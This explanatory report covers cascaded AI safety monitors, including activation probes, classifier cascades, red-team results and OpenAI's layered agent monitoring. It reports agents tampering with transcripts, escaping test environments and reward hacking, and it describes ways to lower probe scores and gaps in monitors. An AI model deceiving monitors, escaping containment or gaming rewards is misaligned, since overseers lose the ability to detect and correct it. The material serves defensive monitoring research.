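Suppose two exchanges each have 1,000 tokens. In the harmful one, each token in a 20-token passage gets a logit of 6. In the benign one, a question about the history of medicine, only the word "anthrax" gets a logit of 6. All other tokens in both exchanges get −2.

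| Method | Score for the exchange | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all the logits | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | highest single logit | 6 | 6 |
| Exponential moving average | highest value of a running average that gives the newest token half the weight | about 6 | 2 |
| Attention | average with learned weights, here 50 times as high on suspicious tokens | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over any 16 tokens in a row | 6 | −1.5 |

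The mean almost loses the harmful passage among 980 harmless tokens. The maximum finds it but can't tell it from one alarming word.

An exponential moving average updates a running score m at each token,

m_t = αz_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1),

and the highest m_t becomes the score for the exchange. With α at 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues use, one word is enough to push the benign exchange above zero. With α at 0.1, the value He and colleagues use, the word would raise the running score only from −2 to −1.2, but the score would also take longer to respond to real harm.

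An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, that determines how much each token counts:

score = Σ_t c_t (v · a_t), where c_t = e^(q · a_t) / Σ_s e^(q · a_s).

The list v plays the same role as w in the simple probe. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. That classification is right for a real researcher, but the example also suggests that someone else might lower the score by claiming to be one.

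The maximum of rolling means does best on the invented pair because the harm is in one unbroken passage. In experiments, however, McKenzie and colleagues found that attention did best, with the mean and a related weighted average close behind, while the maximum and the maximum of rolling means were less consistent. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues, looking for cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini, got better results by combining attention with rolling means. They took attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and used the highest.

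The combined probe scored 2.6% on the overall error measure, which penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, compared with 3.5% for ordinary attention, 6.2% for the mean and 8.6% for the exponential moving average. Part of the gap comes from very long inputs, on which the mean and ordinary attention do badly. The moving average instead raised too many false alarms, flagging 75% of the harmless security conversations written to resemble multi-turn attacks, though it missed only 5% of the attacks themselves.

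The choice of probe design affected error much more than the random starting point of training did. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points. Choosing the run that did best on validation data instead of a typical one usually reduced the error by about 0.3 percentage points, while moving from the mean to the best design reduced it by about 3.9.

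### How Anthropic trains its probe

Anthropic wanted a probe that could stop a reply partway through. The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token without knowing how the exchange will end. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the following procedure.

1. Anthropic starts with exchanges, largely synthetic, and has a large classifier estimate how likely each is to be harmful. Plain yes-or-no labels worked about as well. A quarter of the available exchanges was enough, since adding more did not improve the probe.
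2. The monitored model processes each exchange. At every token, the probe combines the activations from all the layers into one logit, z_t.
3. Training averages each logit with the 15 before it:

   z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

   One word with a freakishly high score can no longer condemn an exchange, because its neighbors have to score high too.
4. At each position, training computes the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. With p̄_t as the probability that corresponds to z̄_t, the penalty ℓ_t is −ln p̄_t if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p̄_t) if it is harmless.
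5. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is a weighted sum of these penalties:

   loss = Σ_t λ_t ℓ_t, where λ_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s).

   This is called softmax weighting. The weights add up to 1, and the positions that look most harmful get nearly all of it.

In use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

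The weighting is there because many harmful exchanges begin with harmless openings that could just as well lead to harmless exchanges. If the two outcomes are equally common in the training data, an ordinary loss pushes the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

Suppose half the positions in a harmful exchange belong to a harmless opening and half to harmful instructions, and the probe correctly gives them averaged logits of −4 and 4. An unweighted average of the penalties would still be about 2.0, almost all of it from the opening, because the whole exchange is labeled "harmful". With softmax weighting, each harmful position counts about 3,000 times as much as an opening position, and the loss falls to about 0.02, so training does little to raise the opening's score. The weights still add up to 1, so scoring the entire exchange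 as harmless, with every position at −4, would give a loss of about 4.

In harmless exchanges, the same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If 100 positions score −4 and one scores 4, the unweighted loss is about 0.06, but the weighted loss is about 3.9. This heavy penalty is appropriate for a system that stops the whole reply at a single flag. It is less clearly appropriate for a first stage, where a false alarm only triggers another check, though the developer can still lower the threshold after training.

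### Testing the loss and the layers

Anthropic tested variations of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and measured how often a harmful answer got through.

The version with neither averaging nor softmax weighting did worst. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. A loss based on the highest score so far also did worse, and it has the drawback of training on only one position at a time.

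The number of layers also made a substantial difference. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used all the layers, and more succeeded against every version with fewer. McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues each used a single layer near the middle of the model, so more layers may have improved their probes. The type of activation may also matter. Many probes use the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. He and colleagues got better results from the separate outputs of the model's attention or MLP components before they join that total. For chemical weapons, MLP outputs improved their main measure by about 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

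Anthropic's full probe beat its smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one. These comparisons treat the probe as the only safeguard, with a threshold high enough for it to refuse users directly. As a first stage, it would use a much lower threshold and miss fewer attacks. However, the attacks were recordings, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

### What a probe costs

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts these operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which it describes as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The total is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many.

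McKenzie and colleagues list the same Gemma model with 62 layers and 5,376 activations per layer. Those dimensions would raise the probe's computation to about 667,000 operations and reduce the ratio to about 12,000. With either set of figures, a probe adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model.

This arithmetic assumes the activations are available, which is true only while the model is running. A deployment log normally contains text, not activations. With the smaller Gemma dimensions and two bytes per number, saving every activation would take about 377 kilobytes per token. At 10 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to nearly 4 petabytes a day. Anthropic found that even during training it was more practical to recompute activations than to store them.

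A developer who wants to use a probe for log review should run it during the conversation and save its scores with the text. Applying a new probe to last month's log would require running the monitored model over all that text again, which would take more compute than using a small text classifier.

### Where probes fall short

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an online interface normally doesn't have that access, and neither does an outside auditor who receives only the log, so both have to use text classifiers.

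A probe's weights are also specific to one model. A successor may have a different number of activations, and even if it has the same number, they need not mean the same things. Anthropic's experiments used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe in its system for guarding Sonnet 4.5 used Sonnet 4.5's activations. Developers should expect to refit the probe for every new model. Light modifications may not require refitting, since He and colleagues' probe still worked after they fine-tuned its model to read ciphers. That is encouraging for developers whose customers fine-tune their models, but it doesn't show that a probe would work on a replacement model.

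Probes also wrongly flag legitimate scientific requests, and Anthropic's flagged more of them than its text classifiers did. McKenzie and colleagues saw a simpler version of the problem when their probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the word "emergency" was removed.

He and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, argue that more benign examples won't solve this, because Anthropic's training data already included many. They blame softmax weighting, which lets a few high-scoring tokens dominate. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and, for benign exchanges, adds a penalty when the scores are uneven. On biological and chemical weapons data it improved on Anthropic's method, with the clearest gains at low false-alarm rates. Some gains were small. In one chemical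 weapons comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the main measure rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, while results varied by about 2.6 points between training runs. Averaging eight windows is also less strict than it sounds, because the windows overlap and can all fit within 23 tokens. The probe still struggled with long professional conversations in which suspicious technical terms appear throughout.

The first stage can flag too much harmless science if the second stage can distinguish it from harmful requests. Deliberate evasion is more worrying, because a harmful exchange that the probe discards never reaches the second stage. McKenzie and colleagues could lower their probe's score by placing a request for ways to harass people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. They also warn that linear probes are vulnerable to attacks designed against them, although these attacks often require access to the model's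 internals.

### Probes for reward hacking

Most of these probes look for dangerous requests or replies, but the interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit for a task without doing what its developer wanted, for instance by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) gives two reasons for using activations. Using a second language model to review everything agents write is slow and expensive, and the text may not be reliable. For example, some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with their transcripts.

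Goodfire looked for a pattern in the activations using difference-in-means. This method takes the average activations on examples that show a behavior and subtracts the average on examples that don't. The result is a list of weights, much like w in a linear probe, and a high score means the activations resemble the first group. The examples were simple, synthetic pieces of code. To check that the pattern was not specific to code, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that scored highest. One was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, and another was about an image-processing system that secretly stored information it would need later.

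These passages are good evidence that the pattern represents something more general than a coding trick. But they are harmless descriptions of cheating, so an agent that reads an article about cheating, or considers a shortcut and rejects it, might also score high. Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when monitoring an agent's written reasoning. The false-alarm rate on honest agents that discuss cheating would be more useful for screening real logs.

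Reward hacking was also common in Goodfire's tests. Across three open models and three sets of agent tasks, Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs, under a definition that includes reciting a memorized solution. A first stage with the running example's error rates would escalate about 50% to 94% of those runs, so a cascade would save little. A developer in that position would do better to use the probe's score directly, either to pause a run or to find and fix the tasks that encourage cheating.

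## The second stage and the results of complete cascades

The second stage examines about 500,000 exchanges a day in the running example, compared with 10 million in the first. A developer can therefore spend 20 times as much on each escalated exchange for the same total cost as running a classifier on the whole stream. The money can pay for a larger classifier, a review of a longer stretch of the log, or a reviewer that searches for evidence.

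### Kinds of reviewer

Anthropic uses a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to read each reply together with its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that such a classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens while the model is still writing. Each score takes all the earlier text into account, but the classifier stores its computations for that text, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch. The output is a score, so the developer can adjust the threshold. The classifier has learned only the kinds of harm in its training data, which in Anthropic's case concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To cover another kind, the developer has to produce new examples and retrain it.

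A prompted general model needs no training. The developer writes instructions that describe what to look for, adds the text to judge, and extracts a verdict from the model's answer. Kramár and colleagues did this with three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, giving each one the user's input but not the reply. The developer can change the policy just by editing the instructions. Better wording may not help much, since eight alternative prompts brought no significant improvement. Because the models returned only a verdict and no score, the researchers could not adjust a threshold or average the result with a probe's score.

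Anthropic has also tested a much larger second stage. A 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog describes placing several cheap filters in front of a dedicated classifier based on the company's largest and most expensive model. The post gives only illustrative costs, so outsiders can't work out the real cost of such a reviewer, because the company kept the model's architecture secret for commercial reasons.

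A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. This takes more compute but helps when the reviewer has to follow a long series of actions. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to its maximum reasoning effort, to monitor its internal coding agents. How much such a reviewer finds depends partly on the agent. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat.

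OpenAI's reviewer flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they had not reported. In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's post *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one reader called this a low bar and asked how the reviewer would do against behavior designed to evade it. A reply, apparently from an OpenAI researcher, argued that the monitored model would have to devise the evasion itself, and that the reviewer would probably detect the planning. This argument is persuasive only if models write down what they intend. The comparison with employees also can't establish recall, because employees and the reviewer could both miss the same inconspicuous failure. A better test would be to plant known cases of misbehavior in the log and count how many the reviewer flags.

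Reasoning models can also use evidence from later in a conversation. OpenAI has used them to search real conversations for failures, on the theory that people react, knowingly or not, when a reply has not helped them, for example by rephrasing the same request a third time. The models could interpret these reactions even when users had not noticed a problem. A blocking classifier never has this evidence, because the reaction comes after the reply. The method is much less promising for detecting misuse, since someone who gets real help with a weapon has no reason to be dissatisfied.

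Besides reading the text the developer gives it, an investigating agent can open earlier parts of the log, run code and compare the transcript with other records. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three auditors of the Hugging Face break-in, said the volume of data made it physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. The same article reports that the technology blogger Simon Willison worries that a misbehaving model may suspect another model is watching and try to deceive it. He would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools. Giving the investigating agent those logs partly answers his objection, because a misbehaving model can write a misleading transcript much more easily than it can falsify records kept outside its reach.

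People are too slow to serve as the second stage on a large stream. At five minutes each, reviewing the 500,000 escalated exchanges would take more than 5,000 people a full working day. Developers therefore put people last, after an automated reviewer has shortened the queue. Apollo Research, which studies unauthorized behavior by AI models, follows this order in Watcher, a monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. According to Inc. Russia, a fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialized check, which can block them or ask a person to confirm them. In another Russian account, *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), a person approves or rejects the action after a more powerful model has analyzed it. Because this review comes before the action, it can prevent the harm, but the agent has to wait.

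The reviewers differ as much in what they read as in how large they are.

| Reviewer | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | the prompt and the reply so far | a score |
| Prompted general model | whatever the developer adds to the instructions, sometimes only the user's input | usually a verdict |
| Reasoning model | the recent conversation, tool calls and the agent's written reasoning | a verdict with reasons |
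| Investigating agent | the full history, plus other records and the results of its own tests | an account of what happened |
| Human | the flagged item, the surrounding conversation and any earlier findings | a decision to act or not |

### A second stage that adds false alarms

A slower reviewer is not always more accurate. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter security model with two modes. The fast mode returns a verdict without writing anything, and the slow mode writes out an answer. In the cascade, the fast mode decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to the slow mode.

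On WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, the fast mode alone caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. Adding the slow mode raised recall to 94.4% but more than doubled the false-alarm rate, to 14.8%. The likelihood ratio, recall divided by false-alarm rate, fell from about 13 to about 6, so a flag from the cascade was about half as strong evidence of harm as a flag from the fast mode alone.

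This couldn't happen if the second stage reviewed only what the first stage was about to flag, because it could only remove flags. Here the uncertain cases included requests that the fast mode would have let through, and the slow mode must have flagged many harmless ones among them. The figures come from Alias Robotics, which makes the model, but a vendor has little motive to exaggerate an unfavorable result. A developer should compare the complete cascade with its first stage alone before assuming that the extra compute improves precision.

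### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Anthropic's strongest pairing, a probe with the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, let through substantially fewer recorded attacks than either did alone. Pairing two text classifiers helped less.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes the difference to how much the scores agree. Anthropic ranked the attack exchanges by each classifier's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The probe's ranking agreed less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the lower agreement probably comes from their inputs. A text classifier computes its own representation of the text, while the probe uses the representation already computed by the model that is answering.

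A simple calculation shows what this is worth. Suppose each classifier's logit equals the ideal score plus an error with standard deviation s, and the two errors have correlation ρ. The error in their average then has standard deviation

s × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

Averaging two classifiers reduces the error by only about 3% if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.9. The reduction is 13% if ρ is 0.5 and 29% if the errors are independent.

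Low agreement between two classifiers helps only when both are good. Random scores would not agree with any classifier's scores, but averaging them in would make the result worse. Anthropic's probe was nearly as robust as the text classifier, so the average combined two useful scores. Agreement was measured on attacks, so it is mainly relevant to misses. The number of false alarms depends more on whether the probe and the text classifier wrongly flag the same harmless text, such as chemistry homework.

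For an exchange that the probe escalates, Anthropic's production system calculates

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

These weights make it hard for a low text-classifier score to offset a high probe score. If the final threshold were 0, an exchange with a probe logit of 2 would stay flagged unless the classifier's logit fell below about −2.4, an estimated probability of harm under 8%. A developer who wanted the second stage mainly to clear false alarms might give it more weight. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, equal weights were close to the best for this pair. The company chose each pair's weights on the same attacks it used to compare the pairs, so the reported gains from combining are probably a little too high.

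Probes may have another advantage when an agent tries to mislead its reviewer. Goodfire's product Silico uses small classifiers on a model's activations, and Inc. Russia describes their signal as harder to fake than outward behavior. That is plausible because a false explanation written for a text reviewer might not remove the signs of cheating from the activations. But McKenzie and colleagues found that changes to the text can also cause probes to make errors, so a developer would have to test this advantage on agents that try to deceive.

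### Anthropic's four systems

Anthropic compared four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

- The last-generation system used one classifier for inputs, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, and a smaller one that read only outputs.
- The exchange classifier replaced both with a single Haiku 3.5 classifier that read the reply with its prompt.
- The two-stage cascade put a small text classifier in front of one built from Haiku 4.5.
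- The production system replaced the small text classifier with a probe and averaged the two stages' scores.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the results of robustness tests in which Anthropic paid people to look for a single attack method that would work on many questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

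| System | Compute, relative to last generation | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

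The cascade had almost the same vulnerability rate as the single exchange classifier but used less than a fifth of the compute. The production system used about an eighth of the cascade's compute.

The evidence that the production system is also the most robust is much weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If each query had the same small, independent chance of success, a system no better than the cascade would have produced at most one about 48% of the time. Even a system with the last-generation rate would have done so about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in other ways, since the four systems guarded three different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through. Anthropic argues that the change of model matters little because the classifiers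 largely determine the whole system's robustness.

Testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, defined here as methods that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. They found four against the last-generation system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the paid program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. An estimated 1,736 hours of testing also found none against the production system. That result shows that such an attack is hard to find, but one may still exist, as it did for the cascade.

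These rates are the number of successful methods per attempt by people who were trying to break the system. One method could be used for many harmful exchanges or none, so the rates aren't recalls, and a developer can't replace the 90% recall in the running example with 0.0051.

Anthropic's headline comparison is with the 0.38% refusal rate of the system it published in 2025, but the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%. The production system refuses about a third less than that version, but more than either the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade. On 10 million exchanges a day, choosing the production system over the cascade would mean about 1,400 more refusals in return for a large saving in compute and possibly better protection.

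Anthropic thanks the UK and US governments' AI institutes and the research organization FAR.AI for testing versions of the system. But the costs, refusal rates and vulnerability counts in the table are Anthropic's own figures, and language models graded whether each answer was detailed enough to count as harmful.

### Checking the cost formula

Anthropic's figures provide a test of the cost formula, c₁ + e·c₂. Let the second-stage classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage cost about a third of a unit and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total should be

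0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The first stage's share is 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, which is the figure Anthropic gives.

The production system's probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the system should use about 0.055 units in total. That is 7.9 times less than 0.43, which matches the drop from 27.8% to 3.5% in the table. Eliminating the first stage's compute would alone have reduced the total by a factor of 4.3, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. With a probe in front, the second stage uses nearly all the remaining compute, so escalating less traffic would reduce the total almost in proportion.

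The formula fits the absolute compute figures less well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three relative to the single exchange classifier, which would put the new classifier at 50% on the table's scale. The cascade should then use about 22% and the production system about 2.8%, but the reported figures are more than a quarter higher. Since both are higher by nearly the same proportion, the factor of three may overstate the classifier's own saving.

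### Anthropic's shadow deployment

Anthropic ran the production system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system's verdicts did not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%.

The escalation rate is close to the 5% in the running example, but the second stage flagged a larger share of the exchanges it received, about 0.9%. In the running example, the second stage flags only 0.1% of the benign exchanges it receives, plus a handful of harmful ones. At Anthropic's rates, a stream of 10 million exchanges would produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags. If only 100 exchanges in the stream were harmful, precision could be at most 2%. This is very close to the pessimistic version of the example, in which the same benign exchanges are difficult for both stages.

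The real prevalence in Claude's traffic could be quite different from the example's, and precision would change with it. The 0.05% includes both correct flags and false alarms, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic the system would wrongly refuse, but it doesn't measure misses.

The cascade also saved less compute in live use than in Anthropic's laboratory tests. On a set of exchanges about weapons, a cascade with a probe beat the Haiku 4.5 classifier with a hundredth of the compute. In the shadow deployment, the cascade escalated 5.5% of traffic, which implies about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything. That is still a very good result, but the shadow deployment figure is the better one for planning a budget.

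### Google DeepMind's cascade

Google DeepMind's cascade for cyberattack requests uses the two cut-offs described earlier, with a probe as the first stage and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or any of the language models alone.

A cascade can outperform both the probe and Flash because it uses each on the cases where it is more accurate. The probe may be more accurate than Flash when its score is extreme, but less accurate when its score is in the middle.

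Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide. The best probes already performed about as well as Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the cascade had little room to improve, and part of its gain could be due to chance. The saving in compute is much more certain. The probes use less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language models, so the cascade's total compute depends almost entirely on how often it calls Flash.

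Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, this corresponds to sending about 2% of cases to Flash, while sending 8% should cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone. The two results therefore probably come from different cut-offs. Sending 2% was apparently enough to do better than Flash alone, and sending 8% reduced the error further. Kramár and colleagues say that running a comparable model on every input could double the cost of the service. If it did, these cascades would add about 2% and 8% to the cost of the service.

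The results helped Google DeepMind deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini, but the published errors come from test sets and the company's own scoring. They can't be compared directly with Anthropic's results because Google DeepMind measured errors on user inputs about cyberattacks, while Anthropic counted successful attacks on a system that also checks replies and covers other weapons. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Anthropic's testers could adapt, so its counts, though small, are more relevant to determined attackers.

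### OpenAI's four layers

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI described a system that looks mainly for misbehavior by its own agents. The system has more than two stages, and each later stage uses more compute on fewer cases.

**Layer 0** consists of activation probes, which OpenAI set to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms. The next layer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, because the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, Diario TI reports.

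Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, which makes it easier to tell a reasonable mistake from a deliberate violation. It looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

**Layer 2** is an investigating agent. According to NDTV Profit, it can check what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the sequence of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses two versions: a security investigator, which looks for cases that need immediate intervention, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, and an alignment investigator, which looks for behavior worth studying even if it doesn't require immediate intervention.

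Layer 3, which OpenAI uses for sensitive workloads, automatically checks transcripts against network records. The most urgent alerts go to the security and training teams.

Some of OpenAI's most important traffic skips the probes and goes directly to layer 1. This includes frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the company trains its most capable models by rewarding success at tasks, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit gives the reason only as "the sensitivity of the probes". This probably means that the probes would flag so much of this activity that they would filter out little of it. It could also mean that OpenAI doesn't trust them to catch enough. Either way, the layer 1 reviewer is the first stage for this traffic and has to read all of it. That costs more, but the probes' misses can't limit recall on this traffic.

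For the same traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to make room in its context window. Long turns therefore delay detection: if an agent broke out ten minutes into a three-hour turn and wrote no summary, the review would begin almost three hours after the breakout. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes, regardless of turn length.

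Diario TI reports that OpenAI uses the system to monitor every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also monitors most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI said it monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings.

OpenAI's monitoring takes far more compute than Anthropic's cascade. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an earlier version, from August, in which probes checked every token and escalated concerns to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the activity it covered. Anthropic's 2025 system added about 23%. If the last-generation system in Anthropic's table added about the same, the production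 system, which uses 3.5% as much compute, would add less than 1%.

The two companies' figures cover different kinds of review. Anthropic's second stage is a small classifier that looks for one family of harms in an exchange. OpenAI's reviewers follow long tasks and decide whether an agent had permission for what it did. Reviewing a fifth of an agent's activity would add 20% to compute if the reviewer used as much compute as the agent did on that activity. Both companies' figures are their own estimates, and OpenAI's may have changed since August.

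### OpenAI's detection times

Detection took about 30 minutes in the replay of the Hugging Face break-in and 15 minutes in the real September escape. In September, the team could investigate while the training run was still underway, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Stopping a model takes much less time than detecting the problem. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that OpenAI has built a system that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own way to shut down. With a stop that fast, most of the remaining delay comes from the reviewers and from the people who have 30 minutes, under OpenAI's limit, to decide whether an alert is real.

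The September case is good evidence that the system can work under real conditions, but it is one incident. The two detection times can't establish recall, because they include only incidents OpenAI knows about. They also don't show how many false alarms its staff had to clear. The replay was not independently validated, and OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the Hugging Face break-in, so its engineers knew what that incident looked like before they tested the monitors on it. Outsiders could test the system better by running it on recordings of incidents its designers had never seen, mixed with a large amount of ordinary agent work.

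## Training data when harmful examples are scarce

A classifier learns from labeled examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and a deployment log contains very few harmful ones. At the running example's prevalence, a random sample of 100,000 exchanges includes one harmful exchange on average and has a 37% chance of including none. To find 1,000 harmful examples this way, reviewers would have to read about 100 million exchanges, which would take more than 8 million hours at five minutes each.

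A developer who already has a cascade can find harmful examples faster. The example cascade catches about 90 harmful exchanges a day, so reviewers who checked its flags would have nearly 1,000 after 11 days. But the cascade can already catch all of these, and a classifier trained on them would probably miss the same kinds of harm the cascade misses. Letting a classifier label the log without human review is worse. With the single classifier from the first example, more than 99% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong.

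Logs are a much better source of benign examples than of harmful ones, since a random sample is 99.999% benign without any filtering. Developers need substitutes for the harmful examples, and each substitute differs from real misuse in a different way.

### Examples written from a policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates most of the training data for its classifiers from a policy called a constitution. The constitution lists restricted and permitted kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the restricted list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most dangerous chemicals.

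A helpful-only model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful instructions, writes requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, often several at once. If a new threat appears, the developer edits the policy and generates new data.

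The permitted list includes harmless chemistry, harmless content on other subjects, and harmful content unrelated to chemical weapons, such as instructions for counterfeiting money. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with examples from this list, robustness was over 40% better than when they used only a fixed pool of benign text. Benign examples contain no attacks, but they help a classifier tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry. A classifier that can't do this needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms down, and a higher threshold lets more attacks through.

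Synthetic data covers only the cases the policy's authors thought of, and it has the style of the model that wrote it. If all the harmful examples came from a model and all the benign ones from real users, a classifier could do well in training just by recognizing machine-written prose. Generating both kinds of examples with the same model, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk.

The training examples may also be too easy. Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers were too small to understand advanced chemistry, and larger ones made fewer of these errors. The permitted list may also have contributed, since it leans toward household products and high-school lessons.

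The number of examples a developer needs depends on how well training on one kind of example prepares the classifier for other kinds. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained activation probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three tasks: recognizing high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The median probe needed 22 examples to make half of its eventual improvement on the first two tasks, and 164 on the third.

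Within any one kind of conversation, the third task was no harder than the others. In all three tasks, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 examples of a kind to make half its improvement on that kind. But a probe trained on one way of failing to follow instructions, such as an unjustified refusal, was much less useful for recognizing another, such as contradicting a source document. Training on one kind and testing on the others gave an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. On real conversations, it fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

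A developer can run the same test before deployment by training on one category of the policy and testing on the rest. If examples about nerve agents don't help the classifier recognize help with ransomware, each category needs its own examples. The small totals are less likely to apply to log screening, because AUROC measures performance over all thresholds, whereas a log screen depends on the few benign exchanges with the highest scores. Learning to rank those correctly may take far more data. Sharma and colleagues found that more data kept improving Anthropic's text classifiers, which have many more trained parameters than a probe.

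### Experts, red-teamers and larger classifiers

Specialists can write examples that a general model would get wrong. Google DeepMind had cybersecurity experts collect and label its short attack prompts, along with harmless security questions that resemble them. Experts are slow and expensive, so these sets are small. Their prompts also tend to use the correct technical terms, as in "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", an example from Kramár and colleagues. A novice may not know the term, and a careful attacker would avoid it.

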